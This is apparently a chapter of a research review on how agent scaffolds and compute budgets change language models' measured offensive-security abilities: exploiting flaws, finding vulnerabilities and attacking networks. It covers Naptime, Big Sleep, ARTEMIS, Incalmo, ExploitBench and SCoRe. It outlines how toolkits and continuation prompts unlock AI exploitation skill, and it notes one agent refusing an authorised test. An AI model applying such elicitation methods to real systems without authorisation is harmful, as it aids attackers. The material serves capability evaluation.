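There is good evidence that a scaffold can change a fixed model's score a lot, and that it sometimes changes it very little. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. They also cite a test in which 35 consecutive releases of a single harness brought no significant improvement for a fixed model but nearly doubled its token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three widely used harnesses and found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model. Tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, so a choice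 of harness that hardly affects the score can still greatly change what an attack costs.

Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o's scores on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The model scored 13.1% with no harness, 31.4% in a standard browsing harness and 54.6% in a more elaborate one called WebOperator. The gain from the standard harness to WebOperator (23.2 points) is larger than the gain from no harness to the standard one (18.3 points), but the scores come from different research groups and GPT-4o is an old model.

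On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Guo and colleagues found 20 models with published results in at least three harnesses. The median difference between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, a reasonable scaffold, and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a method that improves a harness automatically. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) points out that Meta-Harness's inventors used the same tasks to improve the harness and to score it, so some of its lead may disappear on new tasks. But Opus 4.6 also scored 74.7% in another harness.

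*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counterevidence. It tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses, along with two companies' own products for comparison. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in the PI harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Each configuration had only one scored run per task, so Claude's five-task lead over GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands could be chance, but its drop from 36 to 19 is unlikely to be.

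Li and colleagues read the run records to find out why. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs across two benchmarks got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this because it usually sets its own time limits. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule stopped Kimi K3 48 times, each time because it kept sending an incomplete edit request. In a harness called openJiuwen, Kimi solved 18 of the 63 tasks, compared with 7 in OpenHands.

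A scaffold can therefore be adequate for one model and poor for another. PI suits a model that manages its own commands, while Kimi needs a harness that accepts its malformed requests. Once the hypothesis allows for this difference between models, it accounts for Li and colleagues' results and for the Qwen exception, where a small fault also affected some models more than others.

The change also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because researchers could call any low-scoring scaffold inadequate after the fact. To avoid this, they would have to name the defect first, repair it and run the model again. A simple first test would be to add a time limit to PI and retest Claude. If Claude still did much worse in PI than in OpenHands, some other difference between the scaffolds would have to be responsible.

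The second half of the hypothesis also has weaker support for dangerous skills than for programming. Apart from the Cybench study, these comparisons tested general-purpose scaffolds, not scaffolds that specialists designed for hacking, such as Google's Naptime. A scaffold built around an expert's way of working may improve performance more than another planner or rater does.

### What this means for the ranking claim

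The ranking claim is that differences between deployed systems come mainly from the weights. ShellBench supported this across a wide range of models but not among the leaders. Li and colleagues' scores show that whether the claim holds also depends on the task. With the same models and the same four general-purpose harnesses, the variance between models is about eight times the variance between harnesses on the hard command-line tasks, but the two are about equal on TUA-Bench, their test of general computer use through a terminal.

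This is because the models differ much more on the hard tasks. In openJiuwen, all five models scored between 62% and 67% on TUA-Bench, but between 8% and 54% on the hard tasks. If the dangerous uses of AI resemble the hard tasks, as advanced hacking probably does, the weights will usually matter more than the choice among general-purpose scaffolds. The weights also matter more when the model upgrade is large. In one SWE-agent setup that Guo and colleagues describe, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a bigger difference than any in the table above.

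The ranking of models of similar strength often changes with the scaffold. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three leading models kept the same order in all three harness settings on long AI research tasks. But in Starace's experiment, excluding the runs with the software fault, each scaffold put a different model first on the harder tasks: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus 4.7 with planner-actor-rater and Gemini 3.1 Pro with planner-then-executor. A government that restricted only the top-scoring model would have restricted a different company's model depending on which scaffold its testers used.

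## How was AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities underestimated?

In April 2024, Meta researchers reported that language models were bad at exploiting flaws in small programs. In June, two Google researchers put some of the same models in a scaffold built for security work. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one part of Meta's test rose from near zero to perfect.

### Meta's test

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) describe the test in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*. Software generated most of the challenges, which were programs of about 100 lines with a planted flaw. It also generated an input that triggered the flaw, so the researchers knew each challenge had a solution. Because the programs were new, models couldn't have memorised the answers.

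The model received the source code and had to reply with an input that exploited the flaw. In the buffer-overflow challenges, the program copied its input into a fixed-size space in memory, and an input that was too long overwrote whatever was stored next to that space. A model scored 0.5 if it changed a neighbouring value and 1 if it changed that value to the one specified by the challenge.

The model had to answer in a machine-readable format that left no room for reasoning, and it couldn't run the program or correct a mistake. Bhatt and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 didn't support the format.

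GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on the buffer-overflow challenges, and most models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "have a ways to go" on the benchmark and, in their present state, "aren't likely to disrupt" attack and defence. They also noticed that models that were better at coding scored higher, and suggested that the ability to exploit flaws might grow with general coding ability. Anthropic later explained Mythos's skill at exploiting flaws in much the same way.

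Other researchers were also pessimistic. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) reports that eight models reasoned incorrectly and gave inconsistent answers when tested on 228 code scenarios.

### The five principles of Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. They thought Meta's tasks were unrealistically difficult because the model couldn't work as a human researcher does, by guessing where a flaw might be, testing the guess and revising it. They built Project Naptime, a scaffold that let a model work in a similar way.

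Glazunov and Brand call the first principle "space for reasoning". The model can write out its thinking before it acts, which they found consistently made its answers more accurate.

An interactive environment lets the model run the program and see the result, so if an input is slightly too short, the model can lengthen it and try again. In Meta's test, such an input ended the attempt.

Specialised tools handle tasks that models do badly or can't do from source code alone. Naptime included a code browser for looking up functions, a Python interpreter for exact calculations and a debugger.

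Perfect verification means that software checks whether an attempt worked. When the model reports a success, the scaffold confirms that the program crashed or produced the required score, so nobody has to judge whether the model's explanation is plausible.

The last principle is to sample several independent attempts, each with up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would explore several hypotheses in one attempt, but this was very inefficient. Starting again worked better, and the automatic check could pick out any attempt that succeeded.

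### The same models with and without Naptime

Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's original prompt and got similarly low scores. They then compared it with Naptime, allowing up to 20 attempts at each buffer-overflow challenge in both cases:

| Model | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 |

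Google advertised an improvement of "up to 20x", which compares Meta's single-attempt score of 0.05 with a score from 20 attempts. Most of the gain remains with a single attempt, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with Meta's prompt and 0.71 in Naptime.

The scores with Meta's prompt are also less impressive than they look. All the successes were partial, so GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 by getting half credit on about 40% of the challenges. To get half credit, a model only had to produce an input whose length fell within a narrow range. The GPT models' answers varied more than the Gemini models', so the GPT models were more likely to hit that range. This is probably why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored far above Gemini 1.5 Pro with Meta's prompt but far below it in Naptime.

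### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

The two GPT models show why it can be hard to say how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo with Meta's prompt, which scored 0.19, the gains are:

better model alone: 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01

scaffold alone: 0.21 − 0.19 = 0.02

both together: 1.00 − 0.19 = 0.81

interaction: 0.81 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.78

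Almost all of the gain appears only when the better model and the scaffold are combined. If we add the better model first, it adds 0.01 and the scaffold adds the remaining 0.80. If we add the scaffold first, it adds 0.02 and the model adds 0.79. Averaging over the two orders, which gives the Shapley value, credits the model with 0.40 and the scaffold with 0.41.

The nearly even split comes from weighting both orders equally, which is a convention the experiment doesn't require. The experiment does show that neither change helped much without the other. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model in Naptime has to make several tool calls in sequence, which smaller models couldn't do reliably.

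The split also depends on the wording of the prompt. Meta's prompt didn't mention that the program contained a vulnerability, and neither did Naptime's at first. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in Naptime rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. Part of the smaller models' apparent weakness was therefore due to the missing instruction. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had also reached 0.72, the interaction would have been 0.27 instead of 0.78, and the scaffold would have received more than four times as much credit as the model.

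Naptime helped less on the other part of Meta's test that Google used, in which the model had to make a program crash. Glazunov and Brand found that some of these programs had an unintended easy solution, because they stopped whenever they read an unexpected character. After the researchers fixed this, GPT-4 Turbo's score in Naptime with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Without Naptime it scored 0.32. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.39 on the fixed programs with Naptime and 0.32 without it.

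Both of those conditions included AddressSanitizer, a program that makes memory errors easier to detect. When the models had one attempt at the fixed programs, adding AddressSanitizer raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.12 to 0.26, and adding the rest of Naptime raised it only to 0.32. The rest of Naptime lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.27 to 0.22. The buffer-overflow result is therefore the most favorable one for the scaffold.

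### From test programs to real software

Glazunov and Brand warned that these challenges leave out much of the difficulty of real security research. Every test program contains a flaw, and the model always knows how its input reaches the program. In a large system, a researcher has to work out where to look and what an attacker could control.

Project Zero and Google DeepMind then developed Naptime into an agent called Big Sleep. In October 2024, Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown flaw of this kind in widely used software.

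The researchers made the search easier by giving the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related problems. The agent's early test failed because it needed an extension that wasn't installed. The agent read the error message, looked for a built-in feature it could use instead, and eventually crashed the program. The crash came from a slightly different bug than the one it had been looking for, and the agent explained the bug much more precisely after seeing the crash. An agent that had to answer in one reply could not have recovered from the failed test.

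The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that had scored 0.02 with Meta's prompt, though Google may have updated it in between. This was one success, and the team didn't report how many runs found nothing.

For comparison, the researchers tried fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. It didn't find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. But their fuzzer wasn't well suited to database queries, and Google Project Zero thought one designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

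Later results are harder to dismiss as luck. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that Big Sleep found flaws in widely used programs, including the video software FFmpeg and the image software ImageMagick. Google also says that Big Sleep helped it identify another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Google's threat-intelligence team supplied part of the information used to identify that flaw.

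Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company now uses these methods on its Chrome browser. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a new harness around Gemini. The harness found a flaw, in the code for more than 13 years, that let an attacker make the browser read files on the user's computer. The team then added a record of Chrome's past vulnerabilities, a separate critic agent, repeated scans and support for other models. Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, check changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

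Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. AI didn't find all of these, since outside researchers also report bugs. The team had received more reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. Google has improved both the models and the software around them since 2024, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

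*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) compared ten human professionals with six existing agents and two versions of a new scaffold, ARTEMIS. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The target was a real university network with about 8,000 computers and other devices.

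In ARTEMIS, a supervisor divides the work among sub-agents and writes specialised instructions for each. As many as eight worked at once. Another component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. Like Codex, ARTEMIS summarises long sessions so it can keep working.

Participants earned points for the difficulty and severity of the vulnerabilities they found. The best professional scored 111.4 and the lowest-scoring one 25.4. The agents scored as follows:

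| Scaffold | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | No findings |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | No findings |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | No findings |

The version of ARTEMIS with several models placed second overall, while Codex, the best existing agent, beat only two of the ten professionals. Those two agents used different models, so only the comparison among agents that ran GPT-5 isolates the effect of the scaffold. In that comparison, ARTEMIS scored about 15 points more than Codex and about 34 more than CyAgent, and it beat half of the professionals.

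Some of those differences have little to do with skill. MAPTA found nothing because it refused the task, although GPT-5 didn't refuse in ARTEMIS. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, whereas the researchers scored ARTEMIS on ten hours of work. A scaffold is partly meant to keep the model working, but we don't know how Codex would have scored if it had been restarted.

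Lin and colleagues attribute the 42-point gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the models, particularly to Claude Sonnet 4 knowing more about security than GPT-5. The other results give that explanation little support. Sonnet 4 scored only about four points more than GPT-5 in CyAgent, and it scored lower on the Cybench hacking challenges, with 35% to GPT-5's 45.9%. The mixture of supervisor models may have helped, or the model and scaffold may have interacted as they did in Naptime. The gap could also be due to chance, since the researchers ran each version on the network only once.

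The stronger version, which placed second, also cost much more, at $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues highlight a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but that was for ARTEMIS with GPT-5, which placed seventh.

The network test was realistic in many ways, but the university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Participants also had about ten hours, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. ARTEMIS made more false reports than the people did. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through one.

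Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each vulnerability in at least one trial. They conclude that it mainly struggled to recognise where a vulnerability might be. Glazunov and Brand said small test programs leave out this difficulty.

### The mistake in 2024

Meta's measurement was sound, since Google got similar scores with the same prompt. Meta's mistake was to draw a conclusion about the latent capability of language models from the effective capability of a very limited system, which gave one reply without tools. For GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow challenges, the elicitation gap was at least 0.95.

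The broader conclusion that models weren't about to disrupt cybersecurity was probably right. Glazunov and Brand agreed that the tools had to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work. But Meta's test was poor evidence for this conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same on it with 20 attempts, so the test could easily have missed a much larger improvement.

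Meta repeated the mistake in July 2024, a month after Google published the Naptime results. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that Naptime improved performance and said they planned to explore scaffolds later, but they still tested models on single replies. They concluded that Llama 3 405B, which did best on the test, was not a breakthrough in exploiting software. They also wrote that current models could not do the many steps of reasoning, with feedback from analysis tools, that finding real vulnerabilities takes. Less than three months later, Big Sleep found the SQLite flaw that way.

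In another test, Llama 3 could run commands against a Windows server, but all its attempts to exploit the server failed. Wan and colleagues warned that attackers might do better with an agent framework or fine-tuning, but still judged the risk low because the model had done so badly without them. That inference was risky because Llama 3 was an open-weight model, so Meta couldn't withdraw it once it was released.

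Leading testers now usually let models run code and respond to the results, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A milder form of the mistake is still easy to make, because a test can hide the effect of a scaffold. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, which correspond to 18 and 17 out of 37. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On the university network, however, ARTEMIS scored more than twice as much as CyAgent, an advantage that a comparison on Cybench alone would have missed.

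A low score can also become outdated quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored near zero on the firm's hardest private challenges until mid-2025, then about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, and is cautious about relying on the limits that remain. The firm tested different models with different scaffolds over time, so its results can't show whether the earlier models were incapable or just held back by their scaffolds. Running a model from early 2025 in one of the later scaffolds would help settle this. If it still scored near zero, the model probably lacked the ability.

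## Can a better scaffold make a weaker model match a stronger one?

In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave language models a toolkit called Incalmo, which turns a model's plan for attacking a computer network into working commands. Anthropic reports that the researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Without Incalmo, no model completed a multistage attack, and the best result was a single stolen file. With it, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others.

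In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 networks, allowing five attempts per network with each setup. With the Incalmo scaffold, the model reached at least one target, such as a sensitive file or an important computer, in at least one attempt on 37 networks. With a command line and a prompt that an expert helped to write, it did so on three. Even with Incalmo, it reached every target on only nine networks.

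The choice of model mattered much less than the scaffold. With Incalmo, ten models, from small to large, each succeeded on six to nine of ten networks. In a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 took data from every database using Incalmo, while Sonnet 4, using the command line instead, got one file. Singer and colleagues conclude that in this field Incalmo's abstractions "are more critical than model size". The ranking claim is clearly false on these networks.

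### The skill inside the toolkit

A model using Incalmo chooses from five tasks: scan a network, move to another computer, gain higher privileges, look for information, and copy data out. The model writes a short program that combines these tasks, and ordinary software carries them out. To move to another computer, for example, the software looks up the target's known flaws and runs a matching exploit from a library. Other parts of Incalmo keep access to compromised computers, record information gathered about the network, and search for routes to a target.

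At the command line, models had to do all this themselves. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of their commands had nothing to do with a successful attack. They also carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly.

Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. When they replaced the five tasks with 19 more detailed ones, none of the ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. In another experiment, they replaced the software behind all five tasks with agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the system failed on all three networks they tried. When they replaced the software for only one task, the system could still succeed on all three networks, depending on which task it was. Each agent had only ten interactions per task and might have done better with more.

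Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan an attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. That is probably right about the technical knowledge, but some of the planning may have come from Incalmo, which can also suggest routes through the network. Researchers could check by replacing the model with a simple program that tries every task on every computer it finds. If that program did nearly as well, most of the planning skill would also be in the toolkit. Caldera, an older attack tool with no language model, failed on the same networks, but that doesn't show whether the model did the planning, because Caldera didn't have Incalmo's five tasks.

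A toolkit like this can supply only the skills that someone has written into it. The simulated networks had known flaws and no active defenders, and Anthropic says the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. On the real university network in the ARTEMIS experiment, Incalmo with GPT-5 found nothing.

### Newer models with standard tools

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without Incalmo, using only a command line on a computer with standard, freely available security tools. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the announcement in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026).

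Anthropic also compared the two models step by step on the Equifax simulation. With only the command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own computer, concluded the environment was too restricted, and stopped before scanning the target network. Sonnet 4.5 scanned the network, identified a program with a well-known flaw, and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. It then used login keys it found to reach the databases.

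The newer model could therefore do by itself some of the work that Incalmo did for the older one. But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five trials on this network, and it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the comparison. The flaw was also the one behind the real Equifax breach, so the training data probably contained many descriptions of it, and remembering a famous exploit replaces only one entry in Incalmo's library.

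In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) ask whether better models will make specialized security harnesses unnecessary. Their harness has 630 lines of code, about an eighth as many as the core of Incalmo. A planner keeps a list of tasks, and a fresh executor carries out each one from the command line. The test network had three Windows domains (groups of computers administered together), and the model started with control of one computer inside the network. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three domains in three of five runs.

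Opus captured user accounts more than twice as fast, but Gemini cost about a seventh as much per account. A cheap model can therefore match an expensive one when the target is easy enough for both. Happe and Cito say tests on networks of this difficulty can now show little further progress.

Their results don't mean that scaffolds are unnecessary. In a few early trials, the even simpler mini-SWE-agent broke into the network but didn't get much further. Happe and Cito expect a given task to need less scaffolding as models improve, but they think smaller models will still benefit from it.

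Yearly test results are a poor measure of how much models absorb from scaffolds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that 55% of models failed the security company Forescout's basic vulnerability research tasks in 2025 and none did in 2026. But Forescout had also switched from chat models to agents that could use a terminal, so the scaffolds changed along with the models, as they did in Irregular's results.

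### Finding Mythos's flaws with other models

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, three security companies tried to find some of the flaws it had found, using models that anyone could use. All three sell security services or software, so they benefit if customers believe that the system around the model matters most. Anthropic sells the model, so it has the opposite interest. None of the three experiments included Mythos.

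AISLE's experiment gave the models the most information. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the one function that contained a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, told them that some of its input came from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

A flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder because it depends on how numbers behave when they exceed their normal range. GPT-OSS-120b traced the full chain of errors, while Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers exceed that range.

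After Fort published the results, a reader gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested the corrected code on more models. Of the six he ran three times each, only GPT-OSS-120b always called it safe, and three reported a flaw every time. Those three models' verdicts were useless for this function, since they were the same whether or not the flaw was there. But the models' explanations of the original flaw were specific and mostly correct, so their reports weren't just guesses. Fort argues that such mistakes make the surrounding system even more important, because something has to filter out the false reports.

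Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test that gave models much less help. The company gave five models the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran each one eight times on each of the two flaws. The models named the correct function as their main finding in three of 80 runs. They did much better when they received only that function. Semgrep says AISLE's prompts practically described how the flaws worked. It recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model reads it, which is close to what Semgrep sells.

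Vidoc Security's method falls between the other two. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company describes choosing the file and having the model divide it into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could read other files to check its ideas. Vidoc and Semgrep both tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so it is possible to see how the same weights did with different amounts of help:

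| Setup | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File in chunks (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Correct function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The two companies scored answers differently. The Semgrep rows count runs in which the main finding included at least part of how the FreeBSD flaw works, or at least two of three elements of the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc required an answer to identify the same underlying flaw or an equivalent one. But the difference for Opus is too large for scoring to explain. Opus could recognise both flaws, but it didn't find them when it had to read a whole file at once.

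Dividing a file into chunks doesn't require knowing where the flaw is, so a real attacker or defender could do it too. But most chunks contain no serious flaw. Vidoc's FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and if a model wrongly reported flaws in half of the harmless ones, someone would have to check about 20 false reports for one file. Vidoc didn't publish the number of false reports, though it says that checking the models' output is a large part of the work.

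Vidoc Security's claim that public models can achieve "much the same results" as Mythos goes beyond its evidence. Both public models it tested found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan, but neither fully identified the flaws in the video software FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The company also didn't try to exploit any of the flaws.

The comparison with Anthropic's work also favors Mythos in some ways. Anthropic's scaffold helped Mythos narrow the search too, by ranking files by how promising they looked and starting many runs in parallel. Mythos could also run the software to test its guesses, which the models in AISLE's experiment could not. Measuring Mythos's advantage at finding flaws would require running it and the older models in the same scaffold, with the same budget, on code whose flaws are unpublished.

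### Searching, detecting and checking

Fort's point that hacking consists of several tasks is useful even if one doubts his conclusion about the moat. An attacker must search a large body of code for places worth examining, detect the flaw in one of them, check that it is real, and turn it into a working attack. A stronger model may be much better at one of these tasks and barely better at another.

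The evidence on searching for vulnerabilities is the hardest to interpret. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counts the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The count began rising when Mythos came out, reaching 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may simply have searched more. Epoch AI concludes that it isn't clear how much better Mythos is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

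Mythos found little in the file-transfer software curl that other tools had missed. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos found one minor flaw and made four false reports. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools. But curl may have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, had early access to Mythos and compared it with other models in the same system. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a test on web applications with known flaws, in which the model had 80 actions to find a flaw and demonstrate it. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. This is better evidence of a lead than the rise in recorded vulnerabilities, though it doesn't separate skill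 at finding flaws from skill at exploiting them.

The lead also depends on whether models are compared at equal token use or equal cost. Ziegler found that Mythos was remarkably accurate for the number of tokens it used, but it is expensive per token. At the same estimated running cost, another model given more time could produce better results. On a fixed budget, a weaker model that searches longer may therefore match or beat a stronger one.

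Losing access to the running website hurt Mythos more than losing the source code did, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Losing the website hurt the other models even more. XBOW's business is testing live websites, so it has a reason to emphasise this result, but Naptime also helped models partly by letting them run the program they were attacking.

Mythos's lead is less consistent in checking. Ziegler reports that it rejected false findings better than many earlier models but sometimes threw out real ones that didn't quite meet the written criteria. When XBOW asked whether commands were safe to run on a customer's site, Mythos was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI finds that Mythos makes fewer false reports overall, partly because it can often prove a flaw is real by building an exploit. A model that can't write exploits gets little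 benefit from a scaffold that checks them automatically.

### Exploiting flaws in a hardened target

Models differ most clearly in how well they turn a known flaw into an attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested this with 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Each model received the fix for each flaw, so it didn't have to find the flaw. Software checked for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. V8's normal defences stayed on, and every model had up to 300 turns in the same simple harness.

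Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models did so on any flaw in this harness, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on one flaw in OpenAI's own harness. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports later totals of 21 flaws for Mythos, counting runs in which the harness encouraged it to continue, and two for the only other model to succeed.

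A better harness from the model's own developer therefore closed very little of this gap, and encouragement didn't close it either. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos averaged 9.90 out of 16 with encouragement and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51.

These results are more independent than the companies' own tests, but not completely independent. Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd, which promotes the benchmark. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, and the benchmark's authors then checked the results and transcripts.

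Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller on *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report 15 for Opus 4.6. Each model ran for two hours in its developer's recommended harness, with some of the usual defences turned off. Mythos's lead may therefore be greatest on well-defended targets, although the two tests also differ in their budgets and harnesses.

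Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). The two ranges overlap. Some early comparisons found the models about equal because they used an earlier version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

In November 2026, Kang, Gwon and Park's *Stopping Is Not the Limit* tested whether a better scaffold could close the gap in exploitation. They ran the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the 21 ExploitBench flaws that Mythos had fully exploited. In the benchmark's ordinary harness, the model almost always stopped long before using up its 2,000 turns, often because it had concluded that further progress was impossible.

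Their scaffold, SCoRe, tells the model to continue. If the model keeps stopping, SCoRe starts a fresh conversation with a summary of the work so far. The summary has to list any claim that something is impossible as unproven, so that the model doesn't treat an earlier guess as a fact. The scores combine three runs per flaw and give the average share of the 16 signs of progress that each system reached:

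| Model and scaffold | Turn limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo, ordinary harness | 2,000 | 32.4% |
| MiMo, told to continue, with ordinary summaries | 2,000 | 53.3% |
| MiMo, SCoRe | 2,000 | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5, told to continue | 300 | 58.6% |
| Mythos Preview, told to continue | 300 | 91.1% |

MiMo also achieved full code execution on five of the 21 flaws with SCoRe and on none in the ordinary harness. Unlike Incalmo, SCoRe contains no exploits and no knowledge of V8. The model's weights already held the skill for those five attacks, but the ordinary harness ended the runs too early to reveal it.

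It is less clear whether MiMo with SCoRe really matched a stronger model. It outscored GPT-5.5 but used more than six times as many turns, and GPT-5.5 might also have improved with SCoRe and a larger budget. Kang and colleagues chose flaws that Mythos had already exploited, which makes its comparison with MiMo somewhat unfair to MiMo. Mythos would score lower on a set chosen some other way. Still, it leads MiMo by 24 points on these flaws despite using far fewer turns. Running all three models in SCoRe with 2,000 turns would help separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the budget.

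## How much does more computation at run time add?

Part of MiMo's lead over GPT-5.5 may have come from its larger budget. Computing time is the easiest thing to add to a finished model, because a user can buy more of it without writing software or knowing anything about the task.

### Ways to spend it

A model can reason for longer before it answers. An agent can take more steps, testing an idea and trying another if it fails. A user can run the same model many times and keep an attempt that works, or have several agents work in parallel while a checking program or another model reviews their output.

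These methods give different results for the same number of tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares four of them, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks:

| Token budget | Longer reasoning | Repeated attempts | One agent with feedback | Proposer and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |

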